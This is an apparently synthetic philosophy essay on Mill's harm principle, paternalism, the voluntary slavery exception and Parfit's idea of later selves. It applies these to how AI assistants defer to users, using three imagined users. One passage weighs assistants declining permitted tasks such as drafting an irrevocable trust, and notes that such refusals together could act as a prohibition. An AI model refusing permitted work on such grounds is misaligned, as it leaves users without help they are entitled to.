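# Harm to a user's future self and Mill's voluntary slavery exception

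## When is a choice only the chooser's own affair?

Liberal political philosophers commonly hold that adults may do as they like in matters that affect only themselves. On this view, governments and neighbours may warn a person against a foolish investment but may not stop it by force. The view is harder to apply when a choice has effects decades later. Someone who signs away their savings at thirty also decides for the person they will be at sixty, who may have different wishes and even a different character, and who has no say. That person is the chooser's later self, meaning the same human being at a later time, considered as having their own interests and point of view. Philosophers disagree about whether a choice that binds or damages a later self still concerns only the chooser. The disagreement now matters in practice because companies build AI assistants to defer to their users for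 much the same liberal reasons.

### Mill's rule

The usual starting point is *On Liberty* (1859), in which the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that people may use power over an adult against that adult's will only to prevent harm to others. Philosophers call this the harm principle. A person's own good, physical or moral, is a reason to argue or plead with them, but not to compel them. Mill counted the "moral coercion of public opinion" as compulsion, as well as the force of law. He applied the principle only to adults because he thought children need protection against their own actions.

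Whether a choice is only the chooser's own affair depends on whether it harms others. For Mill, a choice is self-regarding if it affects only the person who makes it, or affects others only with their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". By "only" he means directly and in the first instance, because almost anything people do to themselves eventually affects someone else. A man who drinks too much, for example, worries his family. Mill grants this, but he says a choice stops being self-regarding only when it does something more definite, such as breaking a duty the person owes to particular people. If extravagance leaves a man unable to pay his debts, he wrongs his creditors by not paying them. Mill adds that the man would have wronged them just as much if he had put the money he owed them into the most prudent investment.

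The clause about consent keeps many acts that affect other people inside the region of liberty. Two boxers hurt each other, but the fight remains their own affair if both agreed to it knowing the risks. The clause is hard to apply to a later self, which cannot agree to anything beforehand and can usually object only after the chooser has acted.

One of Mill's reasons for the rule raises a similar difficulty. He writes that in people's personal concerns "the decision ought to rest with those who are to abide the consequences", meaning that individuals should decide rather than the public. But a person who makes a decision at thirty is often still living with the consequences at sixty. If the thirty-year-old and the sixty-year-old count as different parties, Mill's sentence no longer supports leaving the decision to the younger one.

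### Weak and strong paternalism

Paternalism is interference with a person for that person's own good. In Mill's best-known example, a man is about to cross a bridge that is certain to give way, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thinks a bystander may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. If the danger is only a possibility, the bystander may only warn him, because nobody else can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes an exception for children, the delirious, and anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect.

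The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* explains the example by separating a person's decision from its consequences. A weak paternalist interferes only when something has impaired the decision, as the man's ignorance does at the bridge. A strong paternalist considers only the consequences and would interfere even with a fully voluntary choice. Mill accepts some weak paternalism and rejects all strong paternalism. Many writers call the two positions soft and hard paternalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy varies the example so that the man speaks only Japanese and cannot understand the warning. A soft paternalist may then hold him back until it is clear whether he knows what he is doing.

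*Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, a law article on these definitions, treats soft paternalism as morally uncontroversial and hard paternalism as very controversial. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, gives the argument for hard paternalism, which is that nothing counts against protecting people from self-inflicted harm when someone is able to do it. Some liberals reply with a prediction that a policy of permitting paternalism will do more harm than good in the long run. Others hold that paternalism violates a right of autonomy, whatever its results.

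Weak paternalism is only as clear as the idea of an impaired decision, and several things can impair one. Ignorance is the most obvious. Grief or distress can also stop people from weighing consequences they know well. Addiction can impair later choices even when the first was free. The Victorian Web gives the example of a drug that someone first takes by choice and then cannot give up. Pressure from other people can also impair a decision. The chapter describes a case in which an air hostess who had broken a regulation agreed in writing to let her manager cane her, because the alternative was dismissal or the loss of her flying pay. A court still convicted the manager of assault.

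People who decide in such conditions tend to regret it, and they often thank whoever stopped them, but the chapter does not require their thanks to justify the intervention. If the man at the bridge turns out to be furious, the bystander was still right to seize him once and would be wrong to do it again. Nor does regret prove that the original decision was impaired, since people also regret choices they made calmly and with full information. The weak paternalist has no grounds for protecting the later self in those cases, which are the ones where the later self's standing matters most.

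One way to narrow the gap is to ask by whose standards the person went wrong. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes judgements that are mistaken by a standard within the person's own evaluative point of view, which he takes to include their "true" or "ideal" self, from judgements that are mistaken only by an outside standard. A calm and well-informed chooser can make the first kind of mistake. But an ideal self is not the same as a later self, since the person someone becomes may be wiser than they are now or merely more tired. A theory based on the ideal self's standards therefore does not automatically account for the later self's.

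### Three users of an AI assistant

Developers of AI assistants have written a version of Mill's deference into their instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* discusses the document that describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI wants them to follow a chain of command that includes users' instructions because, it says, it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 edition, puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on regret from that edition. A model may point out that the user might later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its forecast of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made.

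*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its assistant, Claude. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect people's choices "within their own purview", even where people may harm themselves, and also to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing. Anyone who trains a system on instructions like these has to decide, at least implicitly, whether a user's old age falls within the purview of the user who is typing.

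Three imaginary users make the question concrete. All are adults without debts or dependants, so that nobody else has an obvious claim on them.

The first, the companion user, spends several hours a day with a companion chatbot, an AI system designed or used for a continuing emotional relationship. She enjoys it, but she sees less of her friends than she did a year ago and suspects she would find it hard to stop.

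The saver wants help placing all his savings in an irrevocable trust, in which trustees hold the money on fixed terms and he can never take it back. He has read the terms and thought about them for months. He wants the trust to be irrevocable because he expects to be tempted one day to spend the money.

The novelist has finished a book and plans to resign from her job in the morning. She asks the assistant to tell her that the book is wonderful, without asking whether it is.

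Weak paternalism gives some reason to intervene with the novelist, who may be missing an important fact, like the man in Mill's example who starts to cross an unsafe bridge. But there is time to warn her, and Mill would allow only a warning. He defends warning labels on poisons on the assumption that a buyer "cannot wish not to know" what the bottle contains, but the novelist does seem to wish not to know something about her novel.

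The companion user may resemble the person with the addictive drug, or she may have found something she likes. Outsiders are bad at telling which. Discussing seat belt laws, The Victorian Web observes that people readily excuse the risks taken by mountaineers, whom they admire, but assume that a motorist who dislikes wearing a seat belt gains little by leaving it off. Someone who sees no point in talking to a chatbot will likewise underestimate what she gets from it. Whether her use is compulsive is a question of fact, and an outsider's distaste for it is not evidence that it is.

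Weak paternalism does not justify interfering with the saver, because he is informed, unhurried and under no pressure. Any objection to his plan must rest on what it does to the man he will be at seventy.

### Three answers

The simplest answer is that the man of seventy is the same person as the man who signs. Only he gains or loses by his decision, so the choice is self-regarding, and other people may advise him but not stop him. Defenders of this view can still turn the man back at the bridge, and they can still protect the companion user if her habit has overpowered her judgement. But they cannot give any independent weight to a later self's protest against an informed, clear-headed choice, however long and bitter the protest. Many liberals would accept this in order to let people run their own lives.

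Others deny that the later self is wholly the same party. They draw on the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that the links of memory, intention and character between a person now and decades later can be stronger or weaker. If those links are weak enough, the saver at seventy is somewhat like another person to the saver today, and the harm principle might apply between them. But marrying, emigrating and choosing one career over another also shape a later self who has not consented. If lack of consent were enough to stop a choice from being self-regarding, hardly any important choice would be self-regarding.

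Defenders of the view can reply that the harm principle concerns harm, not every effect. They can add that Mill thought harm to others was necessary to justify interference but not always sufficient. Whoever wins a competitive examination disappoints the losers, and society rightly does nothing about it. So even if a later self counted fully as another party, that alone would not justify interfering with the choice. Someone would still have to show that the harm was bad enough and the remedy mild enough.

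We can also set aside the question of identity. Even if the saver's choice is entirely his own affair, his power to bind himself may have limits, because the reasons for letting people direct their lives do not obviously support letting them give up that direction for good. Mill took this kind of view of slavery contracts, in which a person permanently gives another the right to command them. He thought the law should refuse to enforce them. This approach fits the saver's case best, because the troubling part is the lock, not the investment. It hardly applies to the novelist, who can look for another job. The companion user has signed nothing and could leave at any time, so it applies to her only if a habit can close off later choices as a contract does.

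The choice between these answers also affects any use of the Pareto criterion, by which one outcome is better than another if it is better for at least one party and worse for none. A trust might suit a saver now but make him miserable at seventy. If he counts as one party throughout his life and gains on balance, the trust may meet the criterion. It cannot if his present and future selves count as separate parties, because the future self is worse off.

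### Preventing, declining to assist, declining to enforce

Preventing such a choice, declining to help with it and refusing to enforce it are easily confused. A bank that froze the saver's account to keep his money out of the trust would be preventing his choice by force, which the harm principle forbids unless he is harming someone else. An assistant that declined to draft the trust deed would leave him free to call a solicitor. A court that refused, when he was seventy, to hold him to the terms would only be withholding the state's power from his arrangement, and would not have stopped him from doing anything.

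Declining to assist someone needs much less justification than preventing them from acting. Mill concludes that people may in general advise or encourage others to do what they are free to do, but this permission does not imply a duty to help. He hesitates only over advisers who profit from the advice, such as the keeper of a gambling-house, and declines to say whether the law should punish them. He is firmer about sellers of strong drink, whose interest in encouraging excess is "a real evil" and justifies the state in imposing restrictions that would otherwise infringe liberty. A company that earns more the longer the companion user stays online is in a similar position. Its conduct is open to regulation on Mill's own terms, even if the user's is not and even if her later self counts as the same person.

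However, many refusals together can have the effect of a prohibition. Mill objected to taxing drink merely to make it harder to obtain, because a higher price prohibits it for anyone who cannot pay. If most people drafted their legal documents with one of a few assistants, and all of these declined to draft irrevocable trusts, a saver who could not afford a solicitor would in practice lose the option. It also matters whether the refusal is open. Askell and colleagues allow Claude to decline a task without giving its reasons, but not to pass off deliberately poor work as its best. A saver who unknowingly received a defective deed would have no reason to seek help elsewhere, as they could after an open refusal.

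An assistant can defer to a person's choice without granting her request. It can leave the novelist's decision to resign entirely to her and still decline to call a weak book wonderful. False praise would impair that decision by leaving her misinformed about the book's quality, which is the kind of ignorance a weak paternalist checks for in Mill's bridge example.

Assistants, like courts, can be asked to enforce a person's earlier decisions. Suppose the companion user tells her chatbot on Monday to end every conversation at ten o'clock, whatever she says later, and on Tuesday at ten she wants to go on talking. The system can either enforce Monday's decision against her later wish or let her continue, in which case Monday's decision has no effect. OpenAI's warning against acting on predicted decisions does not settle the matter, because the user actually made the decision on Monday and is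 actually asking to undo it on Tuesday. Any rule the developer builds in will favour the user at one time over the same user at another.

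## Mill's argument against enforcing slavery contracts

Mill holds that adults should be free to make agreements that concern only themselves. Near the end of *On Liberty*, he considers what should happen when someone changes their mind after making one, and says that, as a general rule, people should still keep their agreements. As exceptions, he notes that courts do not enforce agreements that violate the rights of third parties, and that they sometimes release someone from an agreement because it is bad for that person. His extreme case is a man who sells himself as a slave. In Britain and most other civilised countries, he writes, the sale would be void, and neither law nor public opinion would enforce it. Mill approves, although his own principle forbids using power over a man merely for the man's own good.

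### The argument step by step

Mill starts from the premise that we leave a person's voluntary acts alone, unless they would harm others, out of respect for his liberty. A person's choice is evidence that he finds what he chose desirable, or at least endurable, and on the whole he does best when he pursues his own good in his own way.

Mill argues that a man who sells himself into slavery gives up all later use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose that justified letting him dispose of himself. We also can't presume that his new position is acceptable to him, because he doesn't stay in it voluntarily. When a free worker stays in a hard job, we can infer that he prefers it to the alternatives, but a slave has no choice about staying. Mill concludes that respect for freedom does not oblige anyone to leave a man "free not to be free".

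Mill has two arguments here, one about liberty and one about evidence, and they cover different cases. The argument about liberty applies only if the sale takes away all, or nearly all, of the man's future freedom. The argument about evidence applies whenever he cannot leave, so it would also cover someone who had kept most of his freedom but had bound himself for life to one disagreeable duty.

Neither argument fully shows that courts should refuse to enforce the sale, because freedom might permit enforcement without requiring it. The missing step is probably that enforcement is itself a use of force and so needs justification. If the slave tries to leave and the master goes to court, officials must force the slave to stay against his present will. They could ordinarily justify this by saying that respect for his choices demands it or that the arrangement is presumably good for him, but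 if Mill is right, neither justification applies here.

Refusing to enforce slavery contracts is milder than prohibiting them, but Saunders, in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle*, doubts that the difference matters much in practice. He takes Mill to mean that the parties may not arrange private enforcement either. Slavery contracts then become effectively impossible if nobody will sign a contract without some assurance that the other side will keep it.

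### Humboldt and the freedom to withdraw

Mill says that his reasons apply far beyond slavery, but that they are limited because ordinary life continually requires people to accept some restrictions on their freedom, though never to give it up altogether. He thinks that people bound by an agreement that concerns no third party should be able to release one another from it. Even if the other party refuses, he doubts that any agreement should allow "no liberty whatever of retractation", except those about money or money's worth. A singer who has agreed to perform every night for ten years should presumably have some way out, while a borrower may have no way out of repaying a loan. Mill does not explain why money is different, but one likely reason is that a debtor can repay without letting the creditor direct his daily life.

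Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian scholar and statesman whom Mill quotes in the epigraph to *On Liberty*, had gone further than Mill. He held that agreements involving personal relations or services should never be legally binding beyond a limited time. He thought either spouse should be able to end a marriage simply by declaring that they wished to, because a marriage fails in its purpose unless both spouses' feelings are in harmony with it.

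Mill thinks these grounds are too simple. A person who encourages someone else to rely on his continuing to act in a certain way, and to stake part of a plan of life on it, acquires new moral obligations to that person. A marriage may also have produced children, to whom both parents owe something. He cannot ignore these obligations, though other considerations may outweigh them. Mill does not accept that they require him to carry out the contract "at all costs to the happiness of the reluctant party". Although they should make little difference to his legal freedom to leave, they make a great difference to his moral freedom. A husband who leaves without considering his family may deserve blame even though the law should let him go. The people he may wrong are his wife and children, and Mill never suggests that he owes anything to his own younger self, who made the promise.

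### Judging before experience

In *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill gives a different reason for distrusting lasting engagements. He defends laissez-faire there and puts the burden of proof on anyone who recommends government interference. Part of his defence is that individuals are the best judges of their own interests, but he lists exceptions, including the person who tries to "decide irrevocably now" what will be best for him at some distant time.

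We normally presume that people judge their own interests well, but Mill thinks this presumption is legitimate only when their judgement rests on actual experience, and especially on present experience. It fails when someone both forms the judgement before having the experience and cannot reverse it after experience has condemned it. Someone taking a first job also judges before experience, but they can resign if the job turns out badly, so staying soon becomes evidence that it suits them. Staying in a contract with no exit is not evidence of this, because the person cannot leave. The only remaining evidence is that they chose to sign, which they may have done at an early age and without any real knowledge of the undertaking. Mill calls the presumption this creates "commonly next to null".

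Mill thinks the law should be extremely suspicious of permanent contracts, and should refuse to sanction them when the parties cannot competently judge the obligations. If it does sanction one, it should do all it can to ensure that the parties enter into it with foresight and deliberation. Since they cannot then revoke it themselves, the law should release them if they make a sufficient case to an impartial authority. He thinks this applies above all to marriage.

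This exception covers more than the slavery passage does, because it concerns what people can know rather than how much freedom they lose. It includes prolonged engagements as well as permanent ones. But it is weaker when someone already has experience of the arrangement. A man might have served the same master for ten years under yearly contracts and now want to make the arrangement permanent. He does not know what it is like to serve without the option of leaving, or to serve at seventy, but he knows much more than a newcomer, so Mill could hardly say that the presumption in favour of his judgement is next to null. The argument about liberty would still apply in full, since he would be giving up all later use of his freedom.

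### What is wrong with the contract?

Interpreters disagree about which consideration justifies the exception in *On Liberty*. The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin thought Mill was accepting a little paternalism, in which the law restricts a man's freedom now to preserve his freedom to choose later. This reading fits Mill's complaint that a man who sells himself gives up any future use of his liberty. But it is hard to say where such paternalism should stop, because climbing a dangerous mountain can also end a person's choices, and Mill leaves that decision to the climber.

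Mill also does not try to maximize each person's total freedom. The philosopher C. L. Ten, in his chapter on The Victorian Web, notes that people often accept a net loss of freedom in return for income or comfort. He adds that Mill considered Mormon polygamy a direct infraction of the principle of liberty, but opposed intervening against it because the women entered the marriages voluntarily. Mill's opposition was, however, conditional on the Mormons letting dissatisfied members leave. A defender of Dworkin's reading could therefore say that Mill wants to protect people's ability to leave an arrangement rather than maximize their freedom.

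Ten concentrates on a slave who changes his mind. After a few years, the man detests his condition, his health is failing, and he refuses to obey, so the master goes to court. If the court enforces the contract, it uses its sanctions to help one person harm another who no longer consents. Ten suggests that Mill may have regarded this as harm to others, in which case refusing to enforce the contract is not paternalism. Ten would let courts enforce a "slavery" contract that had to be renewed often and limited what the master could demand without the slave's present consent.

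This reading is attractive because it gives weight to the slave's later protest without dividing him into two people, which Ten refuses to do. The slave at forty is the same person who signed at thirty, and the master is the one harming him. However, Mill argues from the seller's own liberty and does not mention a harmful master, and Ten offers the reading only as a possibility. The reading also extends to any contract that one party comes to hate. Ten accepts this because he thinks that preventing harm to others is only one consideration, which courts must weigh against the drawbacks of interfering. Slavery then differs from an unwelcome mortgage in the gravity of the harm, but Mill seems to have meant more than this when he said that freedom could not require enforcement.

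Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, focused instead on whether the person signs voluntarily. He argued that hardly anyone would sell himself unless he was desperate, deceived or disturbed. Tests of voluntariness are fallible, and a mistake would be terrible, so the state may do best to presume that no such sale is voluntary. This is weak paternalism applied as a blanket rule. Saunders reasons similarly that if officials cannot tell which consent to maiming is genuine, they may have to forbid it for everyone.

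Feinberg's approach fits what Mill says in the *Principles* about people who sign young and in ignorance. It fits *On Liberty* less well, because there Mill takes the seller's choice to be voluntary and objects anyway. Feinberg's objection would also no longer apply to anyone who passed a reliable test of voluntariness, if somebody devised one.

Saunders proposes a larger revision to Mill's principle, under which the only justification for interfering with someone's liberty is to prevent non-consensual harm, whether to other people or to the person acting. This accounts for both of Mill's examples. The man at the unsafe bridge does not consent to the fall, because he does not know about the danger. The would-be slave does not consent either, because on Mill's view nobody can coherently use his freedom to renounce it.

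The account of the bridge is convincing, but it is hard to see why the slave's consent would be incoherent. A man can understand what it would be to obey someone for life and still want the money more. He may undermine his own defence of the sale if he appeals to the value of liberty, but he has still consented. Saunders could instead require that consent last until the harm occurs. His principle would then lead to the same conclusion as Ten's, and judges would again have to decide what to do about ordinary contracts that one side regrets.

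In *Mill's On Liberty* (ed. Ten, 2008), Frank Lovett traces the trouble to Mill's idea of freedom. Mill considers people free to the extent that others do not interfere with them. He lets society prevent harm to others unless the victim consents, and then has to treat slavery as a special case where consent is not enough. An older tradition understood freedom as independence from arbitrary power, so that a slave is unfree even if his master never gives him an order. This definition explains what slavery does to a person better than Mill's does, but it does not by itself explain why an adult who knows all this may not choose slavery.

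### Labour contracts with an end date

On several of these readings, the sale is wrong partly because it is permanent. Mill's opinion of "coolie" labour fits awkwardly with them. The word, now offensive, was used in the nineteenth century for Asian labourers, many of whom went abroad under contracts that tied them to an employer. *The Political Economy of Indian Indentured Labor in the Nineteenth Century* (Hui and Kambhampati, 2024) describes the Indian system, under which about two million people emigrated between 1834 and 1917. Workers received a fixed wage, lodging and the promise of a passage home. They could not change employers or move elsewhere until the contract ended, typically after about five years.

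In October 1869 Mill wrote to the American economist Henry George about Chinese immigration. He described contracts that bound immigrants to serve particular people as a form of slavery. He wanted to make sure the immigrants knew that the contracts had no legal force, and he particularly favoured making it a crime to enter into them. Hui and Kambhampati, who cite the philosopher Schwan on this point, think Mill objected to the contracts on the same grounds as in *On Liberty*. If so, he cannot have objected to slavery contracts only because they are permanent.

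Permanence could still be important to Mill's argument if he objected because he doubted that the labourers had really consented. Hui and Kambhampati quote a witness to an official inquiry into recruitment for Mauritius, who said that recruits facing five years away from their families thought they were going for two months. But those recruits were Indian, and in his letter Mill objects to the obligation itself without mentioning deception.

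Mill's published books suggest a better explanation. The exception in the *Principles* already covers prolonged engagements, and *On Liberty* favours a right to withdraw from personal service. The argument about liberty applies only weakly to a five-year contract, which leaves most of a life free. But the argument about evidence applies for the whole five years, because a labourer's staying is no evidence that he finds the work acceptable if he cannot leave.

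The letter is still limited evidence. Mill wrote it privately, ten years after *On Liberty*, to a man worried about American wages. He shared the worry and wanted a measure that would check this kind of immigration, which may be why he went beyond non-enforcement to criminal penalties. Comparing his texts can establish what he asked for and which reasons he gave, and it can count against some readings, as the letter counts against any that makes permanence essential. It cannot show that he had a single theory behind passages he wrote over two decades for different purposes, or that his reasons were good. Saunders offers a principle that he thinks Mill could and should have accepted, which is a claim about philosophy as much as about Mill.

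### The case for enforcing the contract

Some philosophers think Mill should not have made the exception. The American libertarian Robert Nozick held that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery, and Lovett notes that many libertarians have agreed, at least in principle. If people own themselves much as they own their goods, it seems they can sell themselves too. Stephen Kershnar has argued that liberals should accept slavery contracts because of the rights they ascribe to adults over themselves. The seller may also have good reason to want enforcement, since few buyers would pay much for a slave who was free to leave.

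The history of indenture supports this last point. Hui and Kambhampati report an estimate that taking one worker from India to the West Indies and back cost about £20, at a time when indentured wages ran from 8 to 20 shillings a month. That was between twenty and fifty months' pay. They also describe the economic historian David Galenson's work on earlier migrants from Britain and Ireland to America, most of whom could not afford the fare. Employers paid it and recovered the money from the migrants' labour, which they could not have counted on doing if the migrants had been free to leave on arrival.

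Mill's distinction between money and personal service partly answers this. An employer could lend the fare and recover it as a debt, while the worker chose where to earn the money. Lenders would face more risk and probably lend to fewer people, so some migrants would never get to go. Anyone who holds Mill's position has to say that the freedom to leave a bad master is worth that loss.

Someone who sells a horse can walk away from it, but someone who sells himself has to stay and obey, and he keeps a will that may come to oppose the buyer's. This weakens the comparison with property. The economist Alfred Marshall, whom Hui and Kambhampati quote, made the related point that a wage worker sells his work but remains his own property. A libertarian can reply that promises, such as a promise to repay a debt, bind even people who regret them. But even if the promise is binding, a court can order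 compensation for breaking it without ordering the man back to work.

It is also unclear how much freedom the seller loses if courts will not enforce the sale. Saunders reports David Archard's view that the state is not being paternalistic when it refuses, because it stops nobody from living as they wish. A man who wants to serve for life can still do so by choosing to each day. But he cannot make his promise binding, so he loses whatever price a binding promise would have brought.

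The British philosopher Danny Frederick took a position between Nozick's and Mill's. He argued that people have to discover by trial what sort of life suits them, and that some may guess they would do best under another person's orders. He would let courts enforce slavery contracts for a fixed term but not for life, because the guess may be wrong. His reasoning is close to Mill's in the *Principles*, but it would allow the kind of contract that Mill's letter called slavery. He and Mill disagree about how long a court may prevent someone from acting on what experience has taught him.

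### The trust, the chatbot and the novel

A slavery contract covers everything the slave does, lasts for life, and lets the master call on the courts to enforce it. Mill's argument depends most on enforcement. A hermit's vow may also be total and lifelong, but if nobody can hold him to it, there is nothing for a court to refuse. Enforcement alone is not enough for Mill to object, since he wants courts to enforce ordinary debts. He objects when an enforceable contract also gives another person command over how someone lives, and his objection grows stronger the longer that command lasts and the more of life it covers.

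The saver's irrevocable trust is permanent and enforceable in court, but it is far from total. He gives up control of his savings but can still decide where to live, what work to do and whom to see. The trust also concerns money, the one kind of engagement that Mill thought might allow no withdrawal. The slavery passage therefore gives little reason to refuse him the trust.

The exception in the *Principles* fits him much better, because at thirty he is deciding irrevocably what will be best for him at seventy. He has thought about the terms for months, so Mill might be satisfied that he has shown foresight and deliberation. Mill would still want an impartial authority to be able to release him if he made a sufficient case.

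The saver may object that he wants the lock because he expects to be tempted. Mill accepted using the law to hold people to their own judgement. In the same chapter he supposes that factory workers would all gain from a nine-hour day, and says they might need a law to secure it, because each would profit by working a tenth hour while the others stopped. But the lock could still protect the saver from temptation if someone else had the power to release the money. A judge or independent trustee could refuse him when he merely wanted to spend it and release it if he fell seriously ill. An assistant that helped him with the deed could suggest such a clause and leave the choice to him.

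The novelist's resignation has none of the three features. She is judging before she has the experience, as people do whenever they change careers, but she can still act on what she learns from it.

Mill's argument about evidence applies to the companion user even though she has signed no contract. Her returning to the chatbot every evening is evidence that it suits her, but only if she is able to stop. If the habit has become compulsive, the hours she spends on it no longer show whether it is good for her, though that would not justify anyone in taking the chatbot away.

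## The argument that a later self is like another person

Mill treats a whole human life as belonging to one person, so a man who ruins his health at twenty and suffers for it at seventy has harmed only himself. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued that this view depends on a mistaken belief about what makes someone the same person over time. Some writers have used his alternative to defend laws that protect people from themselves, because it seems to make harm to oneself count as harm to someone else.

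### Parfit's reductionism

Reductionists about personal identity hold that a person's continued existence consists only in physical and psychological links between earlier and later times. Non-reductionists believe it involves some further fact, usually because they think each person is something like a soul, which must be wholly present or wholly absent. Parfit compares people with nations. France exists, but not apart from its citizens, its territory and the ways people live together there.

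Psychological connectedness consists of direct psychological links, such as when a woman remembers a past experience, carries out an earlier intention, or still holds an old belief. It comes in degrees, because there may be thousands of links between a person at two times or only one. Parfit calls it strong if there are at least half as many links as hold from one day to the next in nearly everyone's life. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of sixty is strongly connected to herself yesterday, when she was strongly connected to herself the day before, and so on back to the age of twenty. She is therefore continuous with herself at twenty, even if few direct links connect her to herself at that age.

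Identity can consist only in continuity. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A must be the same person as C, and strong connectedness does not carry over in this way. Parfit therefore says he is the same person he was twenty years ago, although he is no longer strongly connected to who he was then. But he thinks connectedness matters too. Suppose you learn that in two days you will remember nothing of your life except tomorrow. The chain of memory from each day to the next would be unbroken, yet most people would regard this as a terrible loss.

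To support reductionism, Parfit imagines a long series of possible operations, which he calls the Combined Spectrum. In the first case, the surgeons do nothing. In the second, they replace a few of his cells, and he wakes with some apparent memories of the film star Greta Garbo's life and a new enjoyment of acting. In each later case they replace more cells, until in the last they destroy his brain and body and make a replica of Garbo out of new matter. The person who wakes in the last case is clearly not Parfit. If the question "Is it him?" always has a yes-or-no answer, then somewhere in the series a few cells make the difference between his living and his dying, and nobody could discover where. Parfit finds it easier to believe that in the middle cases the question is empty, meaning that once we knew how much of him remained, there would be nothing else to know.

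A thought experiment like this can show that some beliefs are inconsistent. Anyone who thinks that survival is all-or-nothing, but does not believe in souls, has to explain what the sharp line in the series could consist in. Some philosophers do accept sharp but undiscoverable lines, even for words such as "heap". The experiment cannot prove that there are no souls. Parfit relies on evidence that our mental lives depend on our brains to support that claim, and he concedes that the operations might in principle have turned out differently, with memory and character surviving intact up to some critical point and then vanishing together. In *Personal Identity and Rationality*, Parfit (1982) names the philosopher W. V. Quine as one famous critic of such imaginary cases. Quine doubted that our words have a settled meaning in situations nobody has ever encountered.

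Thought experiments about surgery also cannot establish how much of an actual twenty-year-old remains at sixty. Psychologists have to study people to find that out. The thought experiments do not establish how we should treat anyone, either. In his 1973 essay *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit wrote that his view of identity makes certain moral claims more plausible but does not entail them.

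### The boy who starts smoking

Philosophers have usually criticised reckless people as irrational. On the traditional theory of self-interest, a rational person cares equally about every part of their future, so a day of pain in forty years matters as much as an equally certain day of pain tomorrow. Parfit rejects this, arguing that connectedness is one of our reasons for caring about our own futures and that we will have much less of it in forty years than tomorrow. He concludes that it cannot be irrational to care less when one of the reasons for caring is weaker. This does not excuse someone who cares less about next month merely because it is later, since connectedness hardly weakens in a month.

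One objection is that all of a man's future is equally his. Parfit replies that, in one sense, all his relatives are equally his relatives, including distant cousins and, because species share ancestors, even birds. But his distant cousins could not use this to claim as large an inheritance as his children.

Parfit then considers a boy who starts to smoke, knowing but hardly caring that it may make him suffer greatly fifty years later. If Parfit's account of rationality is right, we cannot call every such choice irrational. He still thinks we should criticise such choices, and concludes that great imprudence is morally wrong.

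Parfit offers two grounds for the moral criticism. The first, which is impartial, is that the boy adds to the total suffering in the world, and it is no excuse that he will be the one who suffers. The second is that people have special obligations to those who stand in certain relations to them, such as their children or patients, and a person's relation to himself in the future may be another such relation.

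Parfit thinks both are easier to accept if we compare later selves with other people. The boy does not identify with the man he will become, and thinks of him as he might think of his friends' aged parents. Later selves also resemble future generations, because we can harm them before they exist and they cannot defend themselves. They "have no vote", Parfit writes, so their interests need protection.

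This leads him to defend paternalism. He argues that we do not believe we have a general right to stop people from acting irrationally, but we do believe we may stop them from doing serious wrong. If great imprudence is seriously wrong, we ought to prevent it, even by coercion. Autonomy, he says, does not include a right to impose great harm on oneself "for no good reason". He adds that the well-known objections to paternalism are as strong as before. These are that it is better for people to learn from their own mistakes, and that it is harder for others to know that they are mistakes.

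The example challenges Mill less than it seems to, because he never applied his principle to children. The smoker would have to be an adult for the example to test the principle. Parfit's impartial ground also does not depend on the idea of later selves. If adding to suffering is wrong no matter who suffers, then the smoker acts wrongly even if he is the same person all his life.

The claim that we may generally prevent serious wrongdoing is also doubtful. Many people think adultery is seriously wrong, but few think that the neighbours may lock someone in to prevent it. Parfit could reply that smoking is more like assault, because it threatens someone's life and health. But then the justification for coercion is the harm, and Mill would ask whether anyone else is harmed.

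### Regan's motorcyclist

Two American legal scholars have tried to show that a later self is like another person. Donald Regan argued in 1974 that some acts we ordinarily regard as harming ourselves in fact harm another person, and Terry Kogan adopted his position in 1976. C. L. Ten quotes and criticises both in his chapter, which is available on the website The Victorian Web.

Regan's example is a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet and later has a serious accident. Regan counts the injured man as a different person "in the relevant respect" if the man would no longer ignore his future wellbeing for small gains in the present. In that case, the rider has harmed someone who never agreed to the risk, so the state can require helmets under Mill's harm principle without appealing to the rider's own good.

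Kogan turned the idea into a test of when the state may intervene. Officials must be able to reasonably predict that future selves will "disidentify" with the present one, or roughly, reject its values and goals. He thought there was evidence that the trauma of a serious accident has this effect.

This account draws on Parfit's early papers but uses a much narrower measure. Parfit asks how many links of all kinds remain, while Regan asks only about the rider's attitude to risk. A person could become someone else in Regan's sense within a week, whereas the change in Parfit's boy takes fifty years. Regan later revised and expanded the essay in *Paternalism, Freedom, Identity, and Commitment* (1983), where he wrote that he had reached no general conclusions in which he had much confidence.

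### Ten's objections

People often change in one respect while staying the same in others. Regan imagines a man who embezzles money and, at about the same time, commits an unrelated assault. A decade later he is honest but as violent as before. Regan would punish him for the assault but not for the embezzlement. As Ten says, we can easily describe this as one man who should answer for only one of his crimes. If we say instead that the reformed embezzler and the assailant are different people, we cannot imprison the assailant without also imprisoning an innocent man who shares his body and all his desires.

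Ten finds the same difficulty with the motorcyclist, who may have made promises that have nothing to do with helmets. If the state punishes him for riding without a helmet, he may be unable to keep those promises. On Regan's way of counting, the state has then interfered with an innocent promise-maker to punish a guilty rider.

Regan's defenders might reply that punishment often affects innocent people. When a court fines a father, his children have less to live on. The police could also stop the rider until he put a helmet on, instead of punishing him. This would delay the promise-maker by a few minutes and make him more likely to survive to keep his promises.

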